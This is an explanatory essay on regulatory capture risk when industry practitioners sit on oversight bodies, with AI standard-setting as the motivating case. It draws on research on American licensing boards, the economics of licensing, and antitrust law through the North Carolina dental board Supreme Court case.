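# Capture Risk When AI Oversight Bodies Are Staffed by Industry Practitioners

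## What is regulatory capture, and why do oversight bodies seat practitioners?

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-making body comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The risk is most obvious where people from the industry sit on the body. American states commonly let working dentists and doctors run the boards that license their professions. Employees of AI companies sit on government advisory councils and on the committees that write technical standards. In September 2026, news reports described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for their own authority to set standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A practitioner member of such a body works in, or takes pay from, the industry it oversees. A public member, called a lay member in Britain, has no financial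 stake in that industry.

### From Stigler's claim to a stricter test

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea of capture its modern form in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", whereas most people assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

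Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Cash is less attractive because new firms enter to claim a share of it, while keeping newcomers out leaves the gain with existing firms. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with half that amount in cash if they had not had to split it with every new refinery. Voters rarely stop such schemes because each voter loses too little to make studying the matter worthwhile, while the industry gains enough to reward a political party with votes and money.

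Occupational licensing fits the theory well because practising without a licence is a crime. Stigler tested, for eleven occupations, whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger and more urban there. Every statistically significant result was in the direction he predicted, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he said himself that his findings were not robust. The theory became much more famous than its evidence justified. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and a fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

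Later scholars often made the problem worse by treating any benefit to an industry as proof of capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives an example. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator, but it is evidence only that one interested observer expected them to.

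Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more narrowly. Regulation must move, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, and it must do so through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture has to do three things:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that a critic could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry;
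- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Without that last step, the industry's gain could equally come from a mistake, a coincidence or a sensible rule that happens to suit some firms. Very few cases meet this standard. The best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Even in that case, Carpenter and Moss consider proof of the industry's causal role elusive. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, and judge that false findings of capture are currently the more common error.

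The hardest part of defining capture is saying what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking to the statutes Congress has passed and treating capture as policy that serves the industry over statutory intent. That works for an agency that operates under a statute, but it helps much less with a body that companies set up for themselves.

Seating practitioners on an oversight body makes their influence easier to trace. If dentists hold most of the votes on a dental board, nobody needs to look for secret lobbying, because the votes are on record. But intent is still as hard to establish, because a dentist who votes for a rule that protects dentists may honestly believe that it protects patients.

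Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still comes out ahead. Finding some capture is therefore not, on its own, a reason to abolish the body. Capture can add rules or weaken them. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for the kind that produces weaker rules or enforcement, and they think most of the recent alarm is about this kind. Licensing boards raise the older worry about barriers to entry. An AI body could plausibly go wrong in either direction, since established developers might welcome costly rules that small rivals cannot meet, as the R Street Institute fears, or might want lenient ones.

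### Three routes to capture

*Material self-interest* is the route Stigler had in mind. By 1930 trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and the railroads fought back partly through state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with trains by serving two or more railway stations, and allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Stigler compared all 48 states and found that limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so were less threatened by trucks. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. An official can also have a personal stake, such as the hope of a later job in the industry. A practitioner member may have a more direct stake, because the decision may affect their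 own income even without such an inducement.

A shared professional outlook can bias regulators' decisions even when they don't expect to gain anything. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) argues that regulators lean toward the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. He recounts that in 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

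The psychology has some experimental support. In one study, experimenters labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak concedes that researchers can rarely isolate such effects in real regulation, where every belief has several possible causes. He also allows that a shared outlook may tilt policy without amounting to capture in the strict sense. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to this route as to the others, so a drift in professional opinion counts as capture only if firms deliberately set out to produce it. That test seems right for diagnosing capture, but it leaves a gap in prevention, because practitioners bring their profession's outlook with them when they take their seats, whether or not anyone planned it.

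The third route is *dependence on industry for information*. If only the regulated firms know how a process works, even an honest regulator may end up basing decisions on facts those firms supply. *Rulemaking in the Shade* examined the limits that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set on toxic air emissions from more than 100 industries. Before the agency published a proposed rule, it had on average 84 informal communications with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then supplied about 81 per cent of the formal comments, and public interest groups supplied 4 per cent. Changes between the proposed and the final rule favoured industry by four to one.

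Those figures show that both access and results were lopsided, but they don't show how many of industry's corrections were right. One agency is also a poor guide to the rest. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) followed 125 rules at the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the communications regulator from the early 1980s to 2009. All three agencies dealt extensively with outside interests, but in very different ways, and the researchers judged the practices of the first two problematic in roughly opposite respects. How a body gathers information seems to matter a good deal, apart from who its members are.

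### Why governments seat practitioners anyway

Justice Stephen Breyer made the case for experts in October 2014, when the Supreme Court heard argument about a North Carolina dental board. He said he would be careful about letting wine merchants decide who may sell wine, but asked about a state that wants brain surgeons, rather than "a group of bureaucrats", to decide who may practise brain surgery. He also worried that fear of lawsuits might tempt medical boards to let in unqualified people. Removing practitioners from boards, or frightening those who serve, may therefore harm patients.

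The shortage of outside expertise looks especially severe in AI. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel writes that the companies regulators would oversee hold almost all the knowledge needed to govern frontier systems. Those companies also pay more than governments do, so regulators struggle to hire. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), who opposes most new technology law, also cites lack of expertise as a reason agencies turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Von Knebel wants regulators to draw on company knowledge while building enough of their own to check it, whereas Dickinson would rather rely on existing general law.

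Cost is another reason. In the 1930s Congress left much of the day-to-day policing of stockbrokers to self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that write and enforce rules for their own industry under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, the reasoning was that direct federal control would have meant more branch offices, a large increase in public spending and rigid rules for a business that outsiders found hard to follow. Advisory panels are cheaper still. Von Knebel describes them as easy, inexpensive and quick to set up, which matters a lot when a government is short of staff.

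Practitioners also make rules easier to accept. According to the SEC, securities firms preferred regulation by their peers to direct regulation by officials. Von Knebel makes a similar point about public consultation, which gives those affected a stake in the result. But firms may accept their peers' rules more readily because the rules are well informed or because they are mild, and acceptance alone doesn't show which.

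The SEC's history gives some reason to be suspicious of self-regulation. In a study of the securities markets in the early 1960s, it concluded that self-regulatory organisations naturally tend to protect their member firms, and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant oversight from the commission. In 1996 the SEC brought proceedings against the brokers' association over price collusion among dealers. The commission still thought in 2004 that the system had generally worked well, but it was judging an arrangement it supervises, so the faults it admitted probably deserve more weight than its general approval. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the argument from expertise, saying that knowledge is wasted unless the regulator has an incentive to make rules that benefit investors.

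### What a body can do with its power

The harm a captured body can do depends on its powers. An advisory body makes recommendations to a government but cannot make binding rules. Von Knebel's examples include Canada's AI advisory council and the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. If practitioners dominate such a body, they still have to persuade an official, who may ignore them. But an official short of time or knowledge may adopt the advice without checking it.

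A standard-setting body is an organisation, usually private, that writes technical specifications which firms or laws may adopt. Following them is voluntary until a statute refers to them or customers insist on them. By then, choices that favoured one firm's methods may be hard to spot, let alone reopen.

Other bodies can bind people directly. A licensing board decides who may practise an occupation, writes its rules and disciplines its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of US brokers, writes and enforces rules under the SEC's supervision, and federal law requires brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. Practitioners on such bodies can shut a competitor out of business without persuading anyone else, unless someone outside reviews their decisions.

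That power raises questions under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or jointly keeping out a newcomer. Breyer said during the 2014 argument that the law's purpose is to stop private competitors from making such agreements. A firm or person harmed by a violation can sue for three times the damage, plus legal fees. The law is hard to apply to dentists who sit on a state board and vote to exclude cheaper rivals, because they act with public authority but are also competitors making a joint decision about competition. The Supreme Court ruled against the North Carolina board in February 2015. Companies that write rules for their own market without state backing have a weaker claim to public authority than the dentists had.

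American licensing boards have made such decisions for more than a century, and practitioners hold a majority on many of them. Most AI oversight bodies are new and have little history. The question is how much the licensing record predicts about what practitioners will do with seats on AI bodies, and which rules on membership, conflicts of interest and outside supervision reduce the risk of capture.

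## What have practitioner-run licensing boards done with their power?

Members of an occupation, often backed by their professional association, ask the state legislature to require a licence for their work, and the resulting statute usually creates a licensing board. The board admits applicants, disciplines licensees and issues regulations that have the force of law. It also interprets the statute, which includes deciding what counts as practising the occupation. Cosmetology boards in numerous states have decided that African-style hair braiding counts as cosmetology, according to *The Power of Licensing Boards* from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that sues states over licensing laws.

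Most licensing board members serve in their spare time. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told the podcast Freakonomics Radio that the working doctors and hairdressers on these boards typically give a couple of days a year to regulating their own profession.

### Who controls the boards

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, searched the statutes of all fifty states and found 1,790 licensing boards, several dozen in most states. The law requires 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, to have a majority of members who hold a licence the board issues. About 78 per cent of boards have explicit power to make rules.

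The 85 per cent figure depends on how one counts boards that license several occupations. California's veterinary board has four vets, one veterinary technician and three public members. Allensworth counted it as practitioner-controlled because five of the eight hold licences from the board, although only half are vets. Counting only one type of licensee per board lowers the total to 1,239 boards, or 69 per cent. She was cautious in other ways, and did not count physicians on acupuncture boards as practitioners, or members whose seats required "experience" in the field but no licence.

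The statutes probably understate practitioners' control. Allensworth also read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than eighty boards, and found that public seats often stood empty and that public members often missed meetings. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters left a public seat vacant for five years. New Jersey's court reporting board is not supposed to have a practitioner majority, but it had one for every decision it made from 2014 on, and at several meetings only two members turned up, both practitioners. Some statutes limit what public members may vote on. The public member of South Carolina's dental board cannot vote on licensing examinations. These boards are about 5 per cent of the total, and many others publish no minutes, so it's hard to say how common any of this is.

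### Strict with outsiders, lenient with insiders

Membership rules don't show what a board does. To find out, Allensworth spent four years watching boards in Tennessee. She attended hundreds of hours of meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*. Allensworth (2025) concluded in *The Licensing Racket* that boards make it too hard to enter a profession and too easy to stay in one after serious misconduct.

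Tennessee's licensing of alcohol and drug counsellors is a good example of how entry requirements tighten. In the 1970s and 1980s the country had too few therapists who could treat addiction, and some leaders of Alcoholics Anonymous groups wanted training and professional standing. The licence was meant to be fairly easy to get, so that more people could find treatment. Tennessee's board at first required 1,500 hours of supervised practice. Over 30 years it raised the requirement to 6,000 hours, which is three years of full-time work according to a book review for the Cato Institute.

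Counsellors defended the extra 4,500 hours by arguing that overdoses kill people, so their work deserved requirements as demanding as any other therapist's. The argument has some merit, but the people making it already had their licences, and the extra hours applied to newcomers. A licence intended to widen access to treatment now took much longer to get.

Boards are just as strict with individual applicants. Tennessee's barbering board turned away Omar Mahmoud, who had a licence to cut hair in Michigan, because he failed a written test on barbering theory, offered only in English. The board also refused Fatou Diouf, a hair braider who told it that its cosmetology courses and exams were unnecessary for her work and that unlicensed braiders harmed nobody.

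According to Allensworth on Freakonomics Radio, Tennessee's medical board put a doctor named Michael LaPaglia on probation after investigators found drugs in his house that he was not supposed to have. He had lost the federal registration he needed to prescribe strong opioids, so he began trading in Suboxone, an addiction treatment that also has a high street value. After he was caught, the board gave him his licence back with much the same restrictions as before. During the pandemic, while under federal indictment, he went door to door selling people who had tested positive for Covid $50 notes saying that they didn't have it. The board revoked his licence after a federal court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but still left him a way to regain it. Allensworth is sure that the board would not have acted without the criminal case and the publicity, part of which came from an article she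 wrote.

The board's wider record looks similar to its handling of that one notorious doctor. It let two-thirds of doctors keep their licences even when it had evidence of sexual misconduct, and about the same share when it had evidence of fraud or reckless prescribing. At the first meeting Allensworth attended, the board gave a licence back to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. Much of the hearing was about how to make him use a chaperone without tipping off his patients.

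None of the members at that hearing knew the doctor or stood to gain from helping him, which is why Allensworth resists calling the problem corruption. Most of them were physicians and saw him as someone who had started out like them and lost his way. This resembles the shared outlook Kwak describes much more than the self-interest Stigler described. It would probably not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody planned it, but it puts patients in just as much danger.

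Doctors who keep their licences after discipline often lose the better jobs, and some end up treating people with little choice of doctor. Allensworth says that 80 per cent of the physicians who work in Louisiana's prisons have a history of major discipline.

### Fees and volunteers

The way states pay for boards makes weak discipline more likely. Licence fees cover all of a board's costs, including the salaries of investigators, who are usually full-time state employees. The doctors on a medical board therefore have a reason to keep fees low for themselves and their colleagues, and low fees pay for few investigations. Legislators have little reason to object, because a new licence costs the state budget nothing.

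Volunteers who meet a few days a year can't investigate much themselves, so boards mostly wait for complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find some of the worst misconduct, because a patient who wants opioids won't report the doctor who sells them, and other patients may not be able to tell bad medicine from good. When a case reaches a hearing, the accused may have a skilled lawyer, while the board members have limited evidence against them and a good deal of sympathy for them.

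Boards act much more readily against unlicensed competitors than against poor work. Tennessee's alarm contractors' board was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about service quality or safety. Some of that gap may exist because anyone can check whether a contractor has a licence, while proving bad workmanship takes an investigation.

Lack of information doesn't fully explain the boards' inaction. Federal authorities arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals in one day for dealing opioids, which gave the boards a public list of people to look at. Allensworth watched meeting after meeting pass without action. When she asked why, she heard that testimony at a licensing hearing might incriminate the accused, and that a trial or plea would soon settle the facts. Both reasons have some merit, but a board can suspend a licence in an emergency without the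 accused's testimony. The criminal cases took a year or two, and in the meantime judges, rather than the boards, restricted what these people could prescribe.

### How licensing spread

Modern licensing laws date from the late nineteenth century and at first covered mainly medicine and law. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025), the best history so far, records the laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. The share of American workers in jobs that required a licence in their state rose from about 6 per cent in 1950 to over 20 per cent in 2020. In this database, licensing had reached almost every major group of occupations by 1950, including hairdressers and manicurists, although Allensworth has said that it stayed within the learned professions until about the 1970s.

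States permanently repealed fewer than 5 per cent of these laws, and some of those repeals, such as the ones for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the trade had practically disappeared. States also eventually replaced more than half of their milder laws with licensing. These were certification laws, which let anyone do the work but reserve a job title for people with the qualification, and registration laws, which require practitioners to sign up with the state without proving any skill.

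To estimate how much professional associations contributed to this spread, Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including physicians, nurses, lawyers, accountants and real estate brokers. Each occupation organised at different times in different states, so they could compare states that had just gained an association with states that did not yet have one. They controlled for lasting differences in how states treat an occupation, nationwide trends in that occupation, and changes in its size and in state politics.

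Within five years of the founding of a state professional association, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation. Regulation here includes certification and registration, which several of these occupations had before licensing. The likelihood was not already rising just before the founding, which makes it more plausible that the associations caused the change. The founding of a national association had no such effect. The effect was largest for accountants, nurses and pharmacists, and absent for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. So state associations seem to have made regulation more likely when the profession wanted it.

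Cause and effect are uncertain here, because practitioners who had already decided to seek a law may have founded an association to get it. In 1906, three years after its own founding, Maryland's nursing association described state registration as the main early work of all the nursing associations, and twelve of the twenty-one had already succeeded. If so, the founding date partly marks the start of a lobbying campaign. The timing is still evidence that organised practitioners deliberately sought these laws and often got them, which is usually the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test to meet.

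Fear of competition also seems to have played a part. Carollo and colleagues predicted how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state before 1940, based on where earlier arrivals from the same country had settled and what work they did elsewhere. Occupations with more predicted competition from immigrants were more likely to be regulated, and many early statutes required practitioners to be US citizens.

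But the same study also has good evidence for the public-interest explanation. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on how serious their errors can be, how complex the work is and how closely practitioners deal with the public. Occupations with high scores were more likely to be regulated, and states regulated them earlier. An occupation one standard deviation above average for the seriousness of its errors was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. Over time, licensing also spread to less risky and less complex work, where the case for it is weaker. The paper retells a possibly apocryphal story from 1952 in which a governor asks a trade delegation whether it wants a licensing law to protect the public or to create a monopoly. The spokesman answers "a little of each", which seems to me about right as a summary of the data.

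### What licensing does to wages, prices and quality

The most careful estimates of what licensing does come from occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who need a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used many such differences to estimate the effect of moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed. Hourly wages rise by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, while employment in the occupation falls by 29 per cent.

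Kleiner and Soltas judged whether licensing leaves people better or worse off by looking at how workers and customers respond to it. If the required training improved the service enough, customers would keep buying it at the higher price and the occupation would not shrink much. Customers valued licensed work more, but only enough to offset about 80 per cent of the price increase, and workers' higher wages covered only about 60 per cent of the cost of the extra training. Licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 per cent, and workers bore 70 per cent of that loss.

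Although licensing costs workers more than it gives them, practitioners probably lobby for it because new licensing laws often exempt people already in the occupation. Those people get the higher wages without paying for the training, and people who enter later bear the loss.

Other estimates point the same way, although their size varies:

- **Wages.** Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, found that licensed workers in 44 countries earned 6 to 19 per cent more than comparable unlicensed workers.
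- **Prices.** Licensing raises the price of services by 3 to 13 per cent, according to a survey of the research at Econlib.
- **Entry.** Licensing leaves an occupation with 17 to 27 per cent fewer practitioners, according to research by Peter Blair and Bobby Chung that Freakonomics Radio cites.

National totals warrant more caution. An older estimate that Allensworth cites puts the cost to consumers at $116 billion to $139 billion a year, but it counts the licensing wage premium as a transfer from consumers to practitioners. If licensed work is better, consumers get something in return for part of that money.

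Whether licensing improves quality depends a lot on the occupation. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 pieces of research on the question. Twelve found no effect, nine found mixed results, five found that licensing improved quality, and three found that it made quality worse. Three of the five positive results are about real estate agents, one is about teachers, and one is about midwives, where early licensing laws were associated with fewer maternal deaths. The measures of quality range from mortality to flight delays and Yelp ratings, so these counts are only a rough guide.

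*The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) covers 38 occupations and 15 million businesses. It found that states requiring licences had fewer businesses per person, and that consumer ratings there were generally no higher and sometimes lower. Ratings are a weak test, because the main argument for licensing is that customers can't judge the service themselves. For example, a patient may give five stars to a friendly doctor who prescribes far too much.

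Several of the best-known critics campaign for less licensing, whoever runs it. The Institute for Justice and the Pacific Legal Foundation, both libertarian law firms, take states to court over it. Miron (2026), at the Cato Institute, argues in *Freeing Workers to Work* that the evidence doesn't support the claim that licensing keeps out bad providers. These groups have turned up some embarrassing facts, such as Louisiana having to argue that licensing florists helped to prevent infections from misplaced floral wires. But they also choose which cases to publicise, and two of the twelve "no effect" results in the Institute for Justice's list come from its own research, on florists and tour guides. Allensworth shares many of their complaints about entry, but she would keep licences for doctors, lawyers and nurses while abolishing many others, and she wants government officials to have more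 power over the licences she would keep.

The evidence does support keeping some licences. Kleiner and Soltas warn that their main result does not cover doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extended their analysis to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated that licensing raised what customers were willing to pay by about 50 per cent, enough to make it worthwhile overall. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with the evidence on midwives and with the finding that riskier occupations were licensed first.

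### How much of the harm comes from who sits on the board?

None of these estimates compares practitioner-run boards with any other kind. Kleiner and Soltas compared states that license an occupation with states that don't. Practitioners control nearly all boards, so the study's 12 per cent loss is the effect of licensing as American states run it, not the effect of practitioner control alone. Even a board of disinterested officials would keep people out if the statute required two years of training.

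The Institute for Justice, a strong critic of licensing boards, acknowledges that legislatures often set the entry requirements themselves and only sometimes leave them to the board. Practitioners can also get what they want without a board. In 2016 the American Optometric Association lobbied South Carolina's legislature to outlaw an online service that let people get prescriptions for glasses without visiting an optometrist. The governor vetoed the bill as anticompetitive, and the legislature overrode the veto.

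The US shortage of doctors may well be another example of the profession's influence. But state medical boards don't decide how many places medical schools offer, so changing their members would not add any. From 1980 to 2025 the US population grew by 50 per cent, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34 per cent, according to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026). The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD group of mostly rich countries.

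Weak discipline has other possible causes. A board of public members with the same small budget, the same reliance on complaints and the same two days a year would miss a lot of misconduct too.

The better evidence against practitioner majorities comes from decisions that boards made at their own discretion. Tennessee's counselling board chose to quadruple its hours requirement. Kentucky's psychology board ordered a newspaper columnist from North Carolina to stop because it considered his column unlicensed practice of psychology in Kentucky, and a court ruled against the board. The Institute for Justice counted at least 30 states where dental boards, or legislatures acting at the dental industry's urging, had tried to shut down teeth-whitening businesses. The case of one of those boards, North Carolina's, reached the Supreme Court.

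Boards that pursue unlicensed rivals while giving licences back to colleagues are behaving as one would expect if their members saw things from the profession's side. Caution about public safety alone would make a board strict with both unqualified applicants and dangerous doctors, and a shortage of money alone would make it lenient with both. Allensworth also noticed that the boards' own lawyers and staff, who had no vote, often knew better than the members.

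Allensworth's evidence on discipline comes mostly from one state, and some of the pattern arises because one kind of case is harder to prove than the other. I think who sits on a board probably explains a fair part of how it uses its discretion, but much less of what licensing costs the economy. Separating the effect of membership from the effect of the law would require comparing boards that apply similar laws but have different members. Allensworth counts only 275 boards on which the law does not give practitioners a majority, and on some of those practitioners still outvote the other members because public members' seats are empty.

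## When does antitrust law reach a board of practitioners?

The main federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, doesn't mention the states. That hardly mattered for fifty years, because courts thought Congress had little power over business done inside a single state. By 1942 the Supreme Court had accepted that Congress could regulate even local activity that substantially affected interstate trade. The Sherman Act's reach grew with that power, which cast doubt on ordinary state laws that restrict competition, such as price controls and licensing requirements.

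The Court first faced the problem in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California ran a programme that controlled the quality, quantity, timing and price of raisin sales, and a raisin producer challenged it. The Court assumed that the programme would have been illegal if growers had agreed on it among themselves. It let the programme stand because it found no sign that Congress had meant to override a state's control of its own officers. This protection, called state-action immunity, covers restraints on competition that a state itself has chosen. But under the same opinion, a state cannot protect private people by authorising them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful.

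Most of the later cases are about that limit. A statute automatically counts as the state's own act, and so does a rule that a state's highest court makes when it acts as a legislature. Anyone else who restricts competition under state authority has to show more. In *Midcal* (1980), the Court considered a California scheme that let wine merchants set prices. It refused to let a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" cover private price-fixing and set two requirements for immunity.

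The first requirement is clear articulation: the restraint must follow naturally from powers the legislature granted. Georgia's hospital authorities failed this test in 2013 because a general power to acquire hospitals did not imply permission to acquire them anticompetitively. The second requirement is active supervision: state officials must have, and use, the power to review particular anticompetitive acts and reject those that don't fit state policy. The Court requires both because a legislature can state its policy so broadly that people who profit from the details get to decide them.

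Cities need only clear articulation to claim immunity, not state supervision. The Court reasoned in 1985 that voters can remove a city government, that it handles many different matters, and that it is unlikely to fix prices for private gain. A footnote in that decision added that state agencies would probably not need supervision either. But in 1975 the Court had refused immunity to the Virginia State Bar, a lawyer-controlled body that was a state agency for some purposes. When a board of dentists claimed immunity, each side could therefore cite an earlier decision of the Court.

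### The North Carolina dentists

North Carolina's dental board had eight members. Six had to be licensed dentists in active practice, and the state's other dentists elected them. Hygienists elected a seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. Members served three-year terms, and the statute gave no public official the power to remove elected members.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent*, at least eight of the ten dentists who served on the board in the relevant period sold the service in their own practices, and some earned tens of thousands of dollars from it. Around 2003, salons, spas and mall kiosks started offering whitening at much lower prices. Dentists complained to the board. Most of the complaints were about the prices, and a few were about possible harm to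 customers.

The board had one of its dentists lead an investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Its chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle" with the newcomers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling whitening providers and manufacturers to stop, many with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. In 2007 it persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against offering whitening, and it wrote to mall operators suggesting they consider expelling the kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering the service in North Carolina.

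The dental statute did not mention teeth whitening, and the board had no power to give orders to non-dentists. If it thought someone was practising illegally, it could ask a state court for an injunction, as any resident could. It could also have written a rule covering whitening, subject to approval by an independent state commission. The board sent its letters without going to either the court or the commission, and no state official outside the board seems to have known what it had decided.

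The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, had brought cases against state boards since the 1980s, including boards of optometry in Massachusetts and dentistry in South Carolina. In June 2010 it filed a complaint against the North Carolina board, which replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune. Kovacic rejected that defence in *Opinion of the Commission* in February 2011, writing for the participating commissioners. He reasoned that because the dentists had an obvious interest in the restraint, the board needed state supervision to be immune, and it had none.

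An administrative law judge at the FTC then found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. The Commission upheld that decision, finding that the board's campaign had reduced consumer choice and raised prices. It rejected the board's safety argument. The board had started sending letters two years before it received any report of an injury, and the evidence suggested that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The Commission ordered the board to stop sending such letters and to correct the ones it had sent, but left it free to sue people it suspected of practising dentistry illegally.

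The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC in May 2013. The board did not ask the Supreme Court to reconsider whether it had harmed competition, so the justices had to decide only whether it was immune from antitrust law.

### A controlling number

The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* in February 2015. It held that if a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers are active market participants, meaning that they practise the occupation the board regulates, the board has antitrust immunity only if it meets both *Midcal* requirements. Everyone assumed that the dental board met the first. It lost because it did not claim that anyone had supervised it, as the second requires.

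Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, argues that professional standards and the wish to keep competitors out can blend in a way that even the professional may not notice. He does not accuse the dentists of bad faith. A board can need a supervisor even if it is neither corrupt nor aware of a conflict, so the legal test is much easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

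Because the board had no supervision at all, the Court had no system to assess, and it said that adequate supervision would depend on the circumstances. The overall test is whether the state's review gives a "realistic assurance" that the board's conduct promotes state policy rather than its members' interests. Four requirements apply in every case:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision, and checking the procedure behind it is not enough.
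- The supervisor must have the power to veto or change particular decisions so that they fit state policy.
- The state must actually make a decision, because the mere possibility that it could have stepped in does not count.
- The supervisor may not be an active market participant.

The Court did not define how many practitioners make up a controlling number. Eight months later, FTC staff (2015) wrote in guidance that does not bind the Commission that the number need not be a majority. They give the example of a board of three electricians and four other people. If new rules need five votes, the electricians can block any rule, so the board needs supervision. It may also need supervision if the other four routinely defer to the electricians and the minutes show that they know little about the board's business, or if the electricians meet separately and issue orders without telling the others.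 Given the empty public seats Allensworth found, practitioners could easily control a board that has a public majority on paper.

The guidance also defines "active market participant" broadly. The term covers anyone licensed by the board, including an orthodontist who has never whitened teeth and a practitioner who stops work while on the board but plans to return. It applies whether the governor or the profession chose the member. Earlier rulings had left that last point in doubt, because the FTC and the Fourth Circuit had both given weight to the election of the North Carolina members by dentists.

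Practitioners hold the majority on most licensing boards, so most boards now need state supervision to be immune from antitrust law. Federal law doesn't require states to supervise them. A legislature can leave its board subject to antitrust law like any other group of competitors, and the FTC's staff think it generally should.

Whoever challenges a board without immunity must still show that its members acted together and restrained competition unreasonably. The FTC's staff say that a board may ban deceptive advertising, and that suspending one electrician out of several hundred for poor work probably does no unreasonable harm to competition. A board may also refuse a licence to someone who hasn't submitted the diploma a statute requires, because that decision involves no discretion. Most of the risk comes from discretionary decisions that keep out a whole class of competitors or control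 prices.

### Alito's objection

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the case was simple. Under *Parker*, the Sherman Act doesn't apply to state agencies, and North Carolina's legislature had created the dental board as a state agency, defined its powers and fixed its membership. He argued that many states already had medical and dental boards when the Act passed in 1890, often made up of doctors and dentists, and that nobody then thought the Act threatened them. In his view, Congress could amend the Act if it wanted to cover such boards.

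He had a good point about *Parker*. California's raisin programme existed to help raisin growers, who had a great deal of control over it. At least ten growers had to request a marketing plan, and growers nominated candidates for the committee that drafted it. The plan took effect only if 65 per cent of growers, who also had to hold 51 per cent of the acreage, approved it. The 1943 Court knew all this and granted immunity without asking whether growers had captured the programme. The new rule also treats a state agency worse than a city, although only the state is sovereign.

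Alito then asked how to apply the test. He asked whether a controlling number had to be a majority, or could be a minority that usually gets its way or a chair who sets the agenda. He also asked whether a dentist who stops practising for a term would still count. States would have to guess how to comply. He wrote that a board of accountants would have no reason to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry.

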